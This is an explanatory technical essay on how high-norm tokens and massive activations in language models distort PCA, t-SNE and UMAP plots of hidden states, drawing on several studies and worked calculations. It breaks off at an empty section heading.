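Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the PC1 share in ten models. They ran each Wikipedia paragraph through the model separately, cut it off after 128 tokens, and kept any special tokens that the model's tokenizer adds. They took hidden states from the middle layer. They subtracted the mean of five million hidden states, computed PC1 from the first 50,000, and divided the squared length of the centred data along PC1 by its total squared length.

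On separate test paragraphs, the share was 99.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, 96.9 in GPT-2, 96.7 in Llama-3.1-8B, 81.9 in Pythia-70M and 69.3 in Gemma-2-9B, the lowest figure. For three models the paper also gives the fraction of tokens with large norms, so we can solve the formula for D. The result is about 47 typical distances in GPT-2 (where 1.40 percent of tokens have large norms), 30 in Pythia-1.4B (2.87 percent) and 220 in Qwen-2.5-7B (1.88 percent). A value of 30 is therefore realistic, though far too low for some models.

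Delisle and Tan tested the effect of text length more clearly when they evaluated a published sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer model. They used 100,000 tokens at each length.

| Tokens per text | Formula with D = 30 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | 87.6% |
| 512 | 64% | 66.6% |
| 2,048 (measured: 2,049) | 31% | 33.0% |

Delisle and Tan do not compare their figures with this formula themselves. The match in the first row is not evidence for the formula, because a suitable D can reproduce any single percentage. Only the other two rows test the formula, and its predictions there are two to three percentage points too low. Part of the gap at 512 tokens arises because some texts were shorter than the limit. The texts averaged about 488 tokens, for which the formula gives 65 percent. Some of the rest may come from content variance along u, which the formula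 leaves out.

The assumption of one high-norm token per text also fails for Pythia. When Delisle and Tan left position 0 out of the evaluation, PC1 still held 80 percent of the variance in the 128-token texts. The fitted distance of 30 therefore combines the effects of several tokens. Two tokens at a distance of 21 would produce the same share as one at 30. Even rare tokens affect the share at such distances. In the longest texts, which consist of shorter passages joined by separators, 22 separators among the 100,000 tokens raised it from 31.6 to 33.0 percent.

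GPT-2 has massive activations only at its first token, which makes it a better test case. Delisle and Tan ran up to 128 passages through several models, first with a limit of 128 tokens per passage and then with a limit of 512. Most passages were short, so raising the limit increased the average length only from about 77 tokens to between 100 and 108. The prediction in the table is calculated from the share at the lower limit and the two token counts.

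| Model | Share at lower limit | Predicted at higher limit | Measured at higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 95.68% | 95.56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.59% | 95.43% | 95.45% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.52% | 70.47% | 70.79% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.41% | 90.12% | 91.06% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.65% | 94.28% | 95.14% |

For GPT-2 and Llama, whose extreme vectors are concentrated at the first position, the prediction is off by about a tenth of a point or less, but the lengths differ too little for this to be a hard test. In the two Pythia models, the share fell much less than predicted. This would happen if longer passages contained more high-norm tokens, because f would then fall more slowly than 1/T. Pythia may not be unusual in this. According to *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Qwen3-8B sometimes has a second high-norm token per text from the middle of the network on. In The Pile, a large mixed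 collection of texts, this second token is usually a digit.

### From layer to layer

D and V both change as a text passes through the model, and the PC1 share changes with them. Delisle and Tan tracked this share through the layers of Pythia-160M, numbered from 0, using 65,705 tokens from 88 articles.

| Stage | PC1 share |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% |
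| Layers 3 to 6 | 92.4% to 93.3% |
| Layer 7 | 90.8% |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% |

In layers 3 to 6, the second component holds less than 1 percent of the variance. In a plot of the first two components, one axis then mostly shows whether a token has a high norm, and the other shows a small part of the remaining variation.

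The share can decline after layer 6 even if the high-norm vectors stay the same length. Between layers 4 and 9, it falls from 93 to 78 percent, which corresponds to a fourfold drop in fD²/V. If the length of the high-norm vectors is constant over these layers, as it is on the long plateaus in Llama-type models, the typical distance of content tokens from their mean must have doubled. The renewed rise at layer 11 is harder to explain, and we cannot tell from the percentages alone which tokens cause it. The share does not rise at the last layer in every model. In a separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B, it was 93 percent at layer 12 and 11 percent at the last layer.

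Two comparisons make it fairly clear that PC1 dominates because of vector lengths that the model acquires in training. The final normalisation rescales each vector separately, without adding information from any other token, and reduces PC1's share of the variance from 64 to 6 percent. In three copies of the model with random weights, the share stayed between 3.7 and 5.0 percent at every stage on the same texts, so neither the design of the network nor the Wikipedia text is enough to produce a dominant direction.

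### Why one distant point is enough

Statisticians described this weakness of PCA long before language models existed. The four points used earlier to illustrate PCA, (7, 4), (6, 5), (3, 2) and (4, 1), have a PC1 along the diagonal (1, 1). A fifth point on the other diagonal through their mean can change this. At (8, 0) it leaves PC1 where it was, but at (9, −1) it turns PC1 by 90 degrees, so that it runs along (1, −1). This happens because the sum of squared distances from the mean along the second diagonal rises from 16.4 to 27.6, while the sum along the first stays at 18. With the fifth point at (25, −17), PC1 accounts for 97 percent of the variance, and the other four points have almost no effect on its direction.

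The breakdown value is the general measure of this weakness. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) defines it as the smallest fraction of the data that, when replaced by arbitrary points, can change an estimate by an arbitrarily large amount. It is 1/n for the mean of n numbers, because changing one number can move the mean by any amount, and about one half for the median.

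A direction cannot go to infinity, so this definition needs adjusting for PCA. Tyler (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, notes that changing a single data point can bring PC1 arbitrarily close to any chosen direction. He suggests treating PC1 as broken down when it is at right angles to its original direction. *Subspace Recovery in Winsorized PCA* (2025) uses the same criterion and proves that the breakdown value of classical PCA is 1/n. The theorem is stated for uncentred data, but the five points show the same behaviour with centring. A larger dataset does not protect against this kind of breakdown, because 1/n tends to zero as n grows, as *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) notes.

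The breakdown value does not specify how far an outlier must be from the mean to take over the first component. By the covariance formula, a single outlier at right angles to the strongest content direction must have a squared distance D² greater than roughly nλ. With 100,000 rows and λ at 4 percent of the content variance, one token has to be about 63 typical distances from the mean. The reported norm ratios suggest that some models have tokens that far out. *Cauchy robust principal component analysis* (2022) also notes that an outlier's influence on the leading eigenvalue and eigenvector has no upper limit as its norm grows.

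A single outlier can determine at most one axis of a two-dimensional plot. *Subspace Recovery in Winsorized PCA* also defines a "strong breakdown", in which the whole space spanned by the first d components is at right angles to the original one. This requires d outliers, so two outliers in different directions are enough for a two-dimensional plot. The high-norm tokens of a given model nearly all point in the same direction, so they usually determine only one axis, however many there are. Two groups of extreme vectors pointing in different directions could determine both.

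Outliers can distort the principal components even when those components explain a high percentage of the variance. Hubert and colleagues give an example with an artificial dataset of 75 points, 14 of them outliers. The first two components explain 98 percent of the variance, but the outliers pull the mean outside the cloud of ordinary points. Ten of the outliers fall inside an ellipse meant to enclose 97.5 percent of normal data, so a test based on the fitted components would miss them.

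Outliers in hidden states are much rarer and much farther away than in this dataset. With one high-norm token in 128 and D = 30, the mean moves by 30/128, or about 0.23 typical distances, and stays well within the content tokens. PC1 nevertheless turns completely toward the outlier. The extreme tokens are also easy to find before running PCA, because their norms are so large.

The word "breakdown" comes from a field where outliers are usually errors, but high-norm tokens are not errors, since the models predict badly without them. Tyler warns that a compact group of unusual points may be the data of interest. A PC1 that points at attention sinks is a correct result for someone studying them, but it misleads a researcher who takes it as a summary of how all the tokens differ.

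### The same model, different plots

Text preparation alone can change the result. For the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan report 95.7 percent with separate paragraphs averaging 77 tokens and 93.0 percent with text joined and cut into 128-token pieces. Starting from the higher figure, the formula predicts 93.0 percent for the longer pieces. Agreement to a tenth of a point is partly luck, but text length is enough to explain the difference.

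Sampling tokens can have a much larger effect. Suppose a researcher uses a model with D = 30 and plots 500 tokens drawn at random from many 2,048-token texts. About four times in five, the sample contains no high-norm token, and PC1 describes the content tokens. Otherwise it usually contains exactly one, which accounts for 900/(900 + 500), or 64 percent, of the variance. Two researchers sampling from the same file of hidden states could therefore get entirely different first axes.

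Evenly spaced sampling makes the problem worse if it starts at position 0. Keeping 20 positions from each text raises f from 1/2,048 to 1/20, which increases the PC1 share from 31 to 98 percent for the same model, texts and layer. In some models, even keeping only each text's final token can include high-norm tokens, if the texts end in a full stop or newline.

If a dominant PC1 stays the same across datasets, that is only weak evidence that it reflects a general property of how the model represents language. The extreme vectors have nearly the same direction in every text, so PC1 would be almost the same for legal documents and poetry. In one layer of Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found a correlation above 0.999 in absolute value between a token's PC1 coordinate and the norm of its hidden state, which makes PC1 there essentially a measure of vector length.

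## What the distortion looks like in PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots

When a first-token outlier dominates the first component of a PCA plot, most of the plot is empty space between that token and the content tokens. If the first token's horizontal distance from the middle of the content tokens is 30 times the width they span, the content tokens take up only 3.3 percent of the axis, or 33 pixels in a plot 1,000 pixels wide. If the distance is 1,000 times their width, they take up about one pixel, which is less than the width of the dots that mark them.

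A content-width is usually much smaller than the typical distance from the mean used in the variance formula, because that distance combines the spread in all directions. If 1 percent of the content variance lies along the outlier's direction, the standard deviation in that direction is 0.1 typical distances, and a range of four standard deviations, which covers most of the tokens, is 0.4. A token 30 typical distances away is then 75 content-widths away, and the strip is 13 pixels wide.

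The content tokens form a thin vertical stripe if the plotting program scales each axis separately to fill the frame, because PC2 still describes them. If both axes use the same scale, they shrink to a dot. The first tokens of hundreds of texts can lie under a single marker on the other side of the plot, because their vectors are nearly identical.

### A stretched axis and a captured axis

Zooming in on the content tokens undoes the stretching, but the horizontal axis still runs in the direction set by the outlier. In the earlier example with five points, the distant point at (25, −17) turns PC1 towards (1, −1). If we zoom in on the other four points, (7, 4) and (4, 1) share one horizontal position, and (6, 5) and (3, 2) share another, 1.41 units away. If we instead compute PC1 without the distant point, (7, 4) and (6, 5) share one position, and (4, 1) and (3, 2) share another, 4.24 units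 away. The zoomed plot therefore suggests a different grouping, along a direction in which the four points differ less.

In this example PC2 recovers the lost diagonal because the data has only two dimensions. Hidden states have hundreds or thousands, so when an outlier determines PC1, the strongest content direction usually moves to the vertical axis and the second strongest is no longer plotted. The horizontal axis then shows each content token's projection onto the first token's vector, which may be unrelated to what the researcher wants to see.

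Repairing a captured axis requires refitting PCA without the outlier or its excess length. *Minimum-Distortion Embedding* (2021) describes a well-known case from genetics, in which a PCA plot of DNA data from about 3,000 people of European ancestry resembles the map of Europe, but only if the outliers are removed before the fit.

A simple check is to correlate the vectors' PC1 scores with their lengths. A strong correlation is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a few outliers are responsible, because gradual differences in length among the content tokens could also produce it. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) runs this check on layer 12 of Gemma 3 4B, then repeats the PCA after scaling every vector to length one.

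### The experiment on GPT-2 and LLaMa

Ning and colleagues measured vector lengths in both of their models before making any plots. They used book passages from the PG-19 collection, each as long as the model's maximum input, and put a BOS token in front of the LLaMa passages. They call their GPT-2 model GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, but number its blocks from 0 to 11. GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks, so either the name or the numbering is wrong. Twelve blocks would fit the smallest GPT-2.

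For most measurements they used only "intermediate" blocks, 2 to 8 in GPT-2 and 6 to 27 in LLaMa, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. They averaged the vector lengths over passages and layers and plotted the result against position. Both models had a large spike at position 0. Other tokens may also have high norms, but averaging hides those whose position varies between passages. If only one of the 64 LLaMa passages has a high-norm full stop at position 20, that vector contributes 1/64 of its length to the average there.

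They then fed every vocabulary item into each model as the first and only token. In LLaMa, the vast majority developed very long vectors in the intermediate layers, which agrees with the similar test by Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Ning and colleagues found this surprising because LLaMa's rotary encoding gives only relative positions, so it does not directly identify the first token as GPT-2's learned position vectors do.

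The average length of these single tokens was low in the first layers, very high in the middle and low again at the end. The lengths of the other tokens in the book passages rose gradually through the network, jumped in the last block and fell after the final normalisation, but never reached the first token's peak. In a figure with one panel per layer, the early and late panels could therefore look normal while the first token dominates the middle ones.

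Their decision not to centre the data could make this worse. For example, a text might have 1,024 tokens, with a first token of length 30 and content tokens of length 1 that share a component of length 0.8 at right angles to the first token. The average squared coordinate is then 900/1,024, or 0.88, along the first token's direction and about 0.64 along the shared component. The remaining 0.36 is spread over all other directions. So the first axis follows the outlier, the second follows the content tokens' average, and neither axis is chosen to show how the content tokens differ. Centring would free the second axis to show those differences.

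Ning and colleagues dealt with long vectors in different ways, depending on the plot:

| Plot | Position 0 | Vector length |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, PCA | left out | scaled to one |
| Attention and feed-forward outputs, PCA | left out | one version unchanged, one scaled to one |
| Attention and feed-forward outputs, UMAP | left out | ignored by cosine distance |
| Sequence positions, PCA | kept | scaled to one |
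| Sequence positions, PCA, for comparison | left out | unchanged |

None of these plots shows position 0 at full length, so the paper documents the long vectors and two ways of handling them, but not the distorted picture itself. One treatment removes the first token, and the other keeps it but scales all vectors to the same length. For sequence positions, the two treatments gave nearly identical plots in GPT-2, which is reassuring because they are quite different. In LLaMa, where the plot has a tail of early positions, scaling made the plot slightly clearer.

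Leaving out position 0 may have mattered less in the plots of attention and feed-forward outputs. Each output plotted is a single addition rather than the running sum, and if LLaMa-7B resembles LLaMA2-7B, the blocks that add and cancel the massive activations are outside the range from 6 to 27.

### Plots that mix layers

Ning and colleagues scaled all vectors to length one in their plot of all layers because the longer vectors of the later layers dominated it, even with the first token (position 0) left out.

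*Fill the GAP* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, explains why length builds up. If a block adds a vector F to a hidden state h, the new squared length is

‖h + F‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖F‖² + 2 h · F.

The length therefore grows unless F points far enough against h to make the last term cancel the second.

This growth gives later layers more weight in a PCA of all layers together, because uncentred PCA weights each vector by its squared length. In the 12-layer GPT-2 that Song and Zhong studied, the average hidden state grew about tenfold in length from the first layer to the last, so a typical last-layer vector counts about 100 times as much as a first-layer one. If the length grew by the same amount at each layer, the last three layers would hold 55 percent of the total squared length and the first four would hold 5 percent. The plot's axes therefore mostly describe the late layers,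 and the early layers may look like a compact cluster near the origin because their vectors are short.

### How t-SNE places a distant token

t-SNE gives every point its own distance scale, so a distant token does not stretch the plot as it does in PCA. For each point i, the method computes the probability of choosing point j as a neighbour,

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/2σᵢ²),

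where k runs over all points except i. It adjusts σᵢ until the effective number of neighbours equals the chosen perplexity. A distant token gets a large σᵢ, and its probabilities add up to one like those of any other token.

t-SNE has this property because van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, deliberately set pᵢⱼ to (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/(2n), where n is the number of points. Each point's probabilities then add up to at least 1/(2n), which pulls even the most distant token towards some of the others. With a single σ for all points, an outlier's probabilities would be close to zero for every pair, and its place on the map would hardly affect the error that t-SNE minimises.

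Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, derived a limit on how isolated a point can look in a t-SNE map. They measure isolation as the gap between the point and all the others, divided by the diameter of the others. In a finished map of a large dataset, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27, however far away the point was originally, provided the others span at least one unit of the map. If the content tokens form a roughly round patch, they therefore fill at least 1/4.27, or 23 percent, of the axis, compared with 0.1 percent in the PCA example with 1,000 content-widths. In their experiments the ratio was seldom above 0.2, so the content would usually fill more than 80 percent of the axis.

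In a t-SNE plot, the content stays legible, but the outlier may no longer look like one. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest. *A more globally accurate dimensionality reduction method using triplets* (2018) reports a test on images of digits in which one point was moved from the cluster of eights far away in a random direction. t-SNE placed it inside the nearest cluster, the zeros, and the clusters' relative positions also changed.

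t-SNE can still show clusters when the data contain many such outliers. Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 distant points to vectors for 2,225 news articles on five topics, and t-SNE still showed the topics. Adding just 220 points in the middle of the data halved a standard score for how well the topics separate. However, the distant points were only about as far away as the data are wide, so the test does not cover outliers as distant as high-norm tokens.

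Unlike these outliers, first tokens resemble one another. In a plot of 64 texts with a perplexity of 30, each first token's neighbours can all be among the other 63 first tokens. By the formula above, the first tokens should form a separate island, and the width of the gap around it would mean little. In a plot of a single text, the first token's neighbours are all content tokens, so it should end up near some of them. First tokens can therefore look like a separate cluster in one t-SNE plot and like ordinary text in another.

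### UMAP under Euclidean and cosine distance

In a footnote, Ning and colleagues state that a few very long vectors can obscure the structure of a UMAP plot under Euclidean distance but not under cosine distance. The reason is that length enters UMAP through the search for neighbours. As *UMAP* (2018), the paper by McInnes, Healy and Melville that introduced the method, sets out, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours of each point under the chosen distance d and gives the link from i to j the weight

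w(i, j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ)/σᵢ).

Here ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and UMAP sets σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is.

The footnote needs some qualification because of this rescaling. A lone high-norm token does not keep its enormous distance in the layout, because full-strength links tie it to the content. *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) shows this on two-dimensional data with two clusters and two outliers. UMAP with 15 neighbours moved the outliers into the clusters, even though it did not have to reduce the number of dimensions. Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP often places distant outliers deep inside clusters, which can make the clusters less distinct, whereas t-SNE tends to leave the outliers at the edge.

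Under Euclidean distance, the main problem is wrong links. For a first token at Ru, where u is a unit vector and R is very large, the distance to a content token x is approximately R − u · x. Its nearest neighbours are therefore the content tokens with the largest component along u, even if they are nearly at right angles to it. Subtracting ρᵢ removes R but doesn't change this ordering. Cosine distance depends only on the angle, so R has no effect on it.

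High-norm tokens still stand out under cosine distance because they also share an unusual direction. In LLaMA2-7B, the average angle Wang and colleagues measured between these tokens corresponds to a cosine distance of only about 0.0015. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern in speech-recognition models, where the vectors of later sink tokens align closely with that of the BOS token from layer 2 onwards. With enough texts, such tokens should form a separate cluster under either distance. *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP* (2024) shows that UMAP can separate a group of similar outliers in this way, using it to pick out 100 chest X-rays mixed in with X-rays of fingers.

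### Stray points that are not massive activations

Ning and colleagues left out position 0 and used cosine distance, but some of their LLaMa plots still had a compressed main group. They fitted UMAP to 100,000 randomly chosen vectors from the intermediate attention and feed-forward outputs, then placed another 500,000 on the map. GPT-2 gave stable results. Of the six LLaMa runs they show, three look normal, two have distant points that moderately compress the rest, and one has a severely compressed main group. Attention and feed-forward outputs remained visibly separate within the main group every time.

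Vector length cannot explain this, since cosine distance ignores it. No vectors were close to zero either, where direction is almost arbitrary; the shortest had a length of 0.87, against a median of 5.73. Ning and colleagues searched the first 15 passages for the stray points of one run and found some in two of them. In one passage, the only stray point among 90,068 vectors was the feed-forward output of block 20 at a full stop in a recipe. The other passage had 137, all from the attention output of block 19 at vertical bars or similar characters used to draw tables. Other occurrences of the same characters were not outliers.

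In the plot, the full stop appeared almost on top of the vertical bars. In the original space, its cosine similarity with one of the bars was only about 0.08, so the two were nearly at right angles. The bars had similarities of around 0.9 with one another, so they could be a real group with an unusual direction, but their closeness to the full stop comes from the projection.

Larger samples made the problem worse, and fits to 500,000 vectors nearly always produced extreme outliers. Ning and colleagues suggest that a few of the 5.8 million vectors may trigger the effect whenever they enter the fitting sample. Their figures are compatible with this. If one such vector is enough to make a fit fail, and half of the fits to 100,000 vectors fail, as in the six printed runs, the full set would contain about 40 of them, and 97 percent of the fits to 500,000 would fail. The table characters among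 the stray points already number 137, more than 40, so most stray points would have to be by-products rather than triggers.

The software may also cause the stray points. Ning and colleagues used RAPIDS's UMAP program, whose manual page, *UMAP*, says the default starting layout is "more susceptible to outlier artifacts" and that the program now switches to a slower update method to compensate. It is unclear whether their version did this, and a full day of adjusting settings did not eliminate the stray points. UMAP can also be unstable on much simpler data. In a test on points from a rolled-up sheet, *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) found that the most sensitive points varied more between runs in UMAP than in the other methods tested. Repeating the fit with a different random sample shows whether a stray point persists, and looking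 up its token and vector length shows whether it is a high-norm token.

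## False clusters that separate early from later positions

Researchers can look up a single stray point, but they may be more tempted to interpret a group of points, especially when a plot coloured by position shows that the group consists of early tokens. Such a group may be an apparent cluster, meaning one produced by a few extreme vectors or by the choice of tokens rather than by the structure under study.

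An apparent cluster can still reflect a real difference in how the model treats tokens. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found that the first attention layer of LLaMA2 already makes first tokens linearly separable from all others, and that a single neuron in the first feed-forward layer distinguishes the two groups perfectly. But the resulting gap doesn't divide the text into an early and a late part, because that neuron puts the second token in the same class as all later ones.

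### Where the early groups come from

The simplest apparent cluster contains only first tokens, whose vectors are nearly identical. The usual numerical checks on clusters don't detect the problem. With 128-token texts and first tokens 30 typical distances from the content mean, the gap between the two groups accounts for 88 percent of the variance, as calculated earlier. A point's silhouette score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score for the content tokens is about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

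In models such as LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or newline in each text forms a second group. If every token after position 0 has a 1 in 20 chance of being one of these, 64 percent of the group falls within the next 20 positions and 99.4 percent within the next 100. In texts of 2,048 tokens, nearly the whole group is therefore in the first 5 percent of positions and has almost the same colour as position 0. Its members are early only because the first full stop or newline in a text usually comes early.

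The vectors of the two high-norm tokens in LLaMA2-7B seem to point in the same direction but differ in length, so both groups lie on one line leading away from the content tokens. A reader might mistake this line for a gradual change from the start of a text to its body.

A third source is the splitting of long documents into pieces. Cutting a 2,048-token document into 128-token pieces produces 16 first tokens, 15 of them from the middle of the document. If the word "river" opens the twelfth piece, it joins the early group. If the cut had come one token earlier, "river" would have been at position 1, among the content tokens. The words in such a group have nothing in common except that a cut fell in front of them. If the software puts a BOS token in front of every piece, the BOS token joins the early group instead. Each piece also has its own first full stop, so cutting adds tokens to the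 second group too.

Late tokens can also end up in the early group. Yona and colleagues fed LLaMA2 long runs of one repeated word and found that the word's vector grew with the number of repetitions until it was about as long as that of the BOS token. A token at the end of a long run attends almost only to copies of itself, much like a first token. If 500 repetitions follow 5 other tokens and attention is spread evenly, the repetitions receive 99 percent of it. Yona and colleagues prove that as the run gets longer, the representation of the last copy approaches that of the word standing alone. When they switched off the neurons that lengthen the first token's vector, the vectors of the repeated words shrank too. A long row of identical dashes in the middle of a document could therefore appear among the "early" tokens.

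### How averaging turns punctuation into a curve

Many studies of position average the hidden states at each position over many texts instead of plotting individual tokens, so that differences in content cancel out. Song and Zhong's position effects are averages of this kind, with the overall mean subtracted. High-norm tokens don't cancel in these averages, because their hidden states all point in the same direction.

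The following derivation is original and does not come from Song and Zhong. Suppose the content tokens have the same mean m at every position, so that the model has no positional structure at all. High-norm tokens lie at m + Du, where u is a unit vector and D is in typical distances as before. If position t holds a high-norm token with probability p(t), the average at that position is

(1 − p(t)) m + p(t)(m + Du) = m + p(t)Du.

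The mean activation at position t shifts by p(t)D along the direction u, where p(t) is the fraction of texts with a high-norm token at that position and D is that token's offset from ordinary tokens along u. If we leave out position 0, and each remaining token independently has a 1 in 20 chance of being a delimiter, then p(t) depends on where the first delimiter falls, since only that one is high-norm. Position t holds it when the token there is a delimiter and the t − 1 tokens before it are not, so p(t) = 0.05 × 0.95^(t − 1).

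| Position | Probability p(t) | Shift with D = 30 | Shift with D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.95 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1.9% | 0.57 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 0.41% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.03% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.0002% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The averages form a line from early positions to late ones, but punctuation alone causes it. With 1,000 texts of 512 tokens and D = 100, PC1 would account for more than 99 percent of the variance among the averages. Leaving out position 0, the usual precaution, does not remove this effect, and no single point in the averaged plot looks like an outlier.

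Averaging over more texts makes the line more convincing. With 64 texts, a full stop in one text moves the average at its position by 100/64, or about 1.6, and the early positions scatter irregularly. The standard deviation of the shift at position 1 is 2.7, more than half the shift itself. With 32,000 texts, the standard deviation falls to 0.12 and the early positions form a smooth curve.

The shape of the curve depends on how the texts begin. The table applies to texts that start mid-sentence, where a full stop can come at any position. If every text instead opens with a complete sentence whose full stop is equally likely to fall at any position from 10 to 30, each of those 21 positions shifts by 4.8 and the others do not shift. The plot then shows positions 10 to 30 as a separate cluster. If a model gave every delimiter a long vector, not just the first, p(t) would be 5 percent everywhere,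 so all positions would shift equally and centring would remove the effect.

### A possible case in Llama 2

First delimiters may explain why Song and Zhong report a stable rank of about 1.00 in many layers of Llama 2, even though the smooth spirals they found in several models need at least two dimensions. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 when all the rows lie on one line through the origin and 2 when two directions share the squared length equally. A value of about 1.00 means that nearly all the squared length lies along one direction, so any spiral accounts for very little of it.

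Song and Zhong had removed the first token because it distorted their plots, and the remaining high-norm delimiters would produce such a direction. This is only a hypothesis, and it holds only if the genuine position effects are small enough. The shorter of the two high-norm vectors in LLaMA2-7B has a length of about 933, whereas a vector with the median magnitude in all 4,096 coordinates would have a length of about 13. D is therefore roughly 70 for the shorter vector and 240 for the longer one. For the stable rank to round to 1.00 in 512-token texts with the delimiter rate used above, the genuine position effects must average less than about 3 percent of a typical distance when D is 70, or 12 percent when D is 240. It is unclear whether Llama 2's position effects are that small.

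If the first token was left in the matrix for this calculation, it would be a simpler explanation for a stable rank near 1, because it has a high norm in every text and its average shifts by the full D. A genuine drift along one direction could also push the stable rank towards 1. Taking the median over texts in each coordinate, instead of the mean, would test the delimiter hypothesis. When only 5 percent of the values at a position are extreme, the median moves by less than a tenth of the content tokens' standard deviation.

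### Positional structure that is real

GPT-2's 1,024 learned position vectors are the clearest example of real positional structure. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) applied PCA to these vectors alone. In the smallest GPT-2, three dimensions hold about 90 percent of the variance, and the vectors form a helix in those dimensions. The plot uses no text, so neither punctuation nor the cutting of documents can have produced the helix. Yedidia tested nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and found a clear helix in all but GPT-2 XL, where it was much weaker.

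Position 0 is an outlier even in this plot, and Yedidia left it out. In OpenAI's models, the early end of the helix also looked frayed. Refitting without the first 100 positions removed the fraying and substantially raised the share of variance in the three dimensions, but it hardly changed the results for the Stanford models. The learned vectors for early positions in OpenAI's models therefore seem to rely partly on other directions. Gibson (2025) adds that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. A separate group of early positions can thus be real rather than an artefact.

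The helix remains visible inside the network. Ning and colleagues averaged hidden states from GPT-2's intermediate blocks by position and plotted all 15 pairs of the first six principal components. Every pair showed a clear pattern across positions. High-norm tokens alone could not produce this, because they shift the averages along a single direction, which would leave no trace of position in the other components.

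Current models don't add position vectors to their embeddings, as Gibson notes, so any positional structure in their hidden states must arise in the layers. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) traced how it arises in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*. They continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens in several versions, some without position encoding. They averaged the hidden states at each position over about 32,000 texts. After the first layer, only about the first four positions stood apart from the rest. By the seventh, the averages were spread evenly over all positions. First delimiters cannot explain that spread, because their effect has practically vanished by position 200 and the texts were about ten times that long.

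Stronger evidence comes from a version of the model in which each token attends only to a window of 512 tokens. Dong and colleagues compared the average activation at each position with the average at a position too late in the text for the first tokens to influence it. They counted a position as distinct if the cosine similarity was below 0.99. The number of distinct positions grew by 512 with each layer. Information can travel one window per layer, so a positional signal that starts at the first tokens should spread at this rate. First full stops occur at the same positions in every layer, so they would not make the number of distinct positions grow.

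Dong and colleagues also deleted the position averages of the first four tokens from the attention computation. In the version without positional encoding, the averages at positions beyond 256 had a cosine similarity of −0.18 with their original values. Deleting only the part of those four tokens that varies with the text left the similarity at 0.9985. They conclude that the initial tokens serve as anchors that give later tokens their positional information. This experiment is harder to interpret than the window test, because deleting the averages raised perplexity from 7.56 to over 1,000. The average of a first token presumably consists mostly of its high-norm vector, and deleting that vector damages a model in general. The version with rotary encoding kept working, although its perplexity rose from 6.06 to 12.28. Its averages at later positions changed far less, with a similarity of 0.85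 to their original values.

Early tokens also have little context, which is enough to create a gradual curve. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the token at position t gives position 0 a weight of 1/(t + 1), which is 1/2 at position 1, 1/11 at position 10 and 1/201 at position 200. The value vector at position 0 is nearly the same in every text, so its contribution remains after averaging over texts and separates early positions from late ones. Between positions 50 and 200, this contribution shrinks by a factor of about 4, while the shift due to first delimiters shrinks by a factor of about 2,000. How quickly a curve flattens therefore helps to distinguish the two effects.

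Ning and colleagues plotted averages of LLaMa-7B vectors scaled to length one. Early positions formed a tail leading into a dense cloud of later positions, but only in plots of the leading components. Pairs of later components showed a uniform cloud. The cause of this tail is less certain. It could be rotary encoding or the growing amount of context. It could also be first delimiters, if they are outliers in LLaMa-7B as they are in LLaMA2-7B, since they too would affect only a leading component.

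The delimiters are probably not the main cause, though. Two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, so a delimiter present in 5 percent of the texts cannot shift the average of the scaled vectors by more than 0.1. Without scaling, the delimiters would have their full weight, so a tail they caused should be much more prominent, yet the unscaled plot was slightly less clear. The delimiters may still contribute a little, because averaging over 64 passages and 22 blocks removes so much other variation that even a shift of 0.1 might be visible.

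The ten clusters in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* are less prone to this problem. They appear in all three models tested (versions of Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B). Every point comes from the prompt's final token, so none is a first token. If the final token had a long vector, it would have one in all ten groups. At the last layer, the clusters stay well separated in Qwen and Gemma but partly mix again in Llama, so even a real positional pattern may be visible at only some layers.

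### Clusters in older embedding studies

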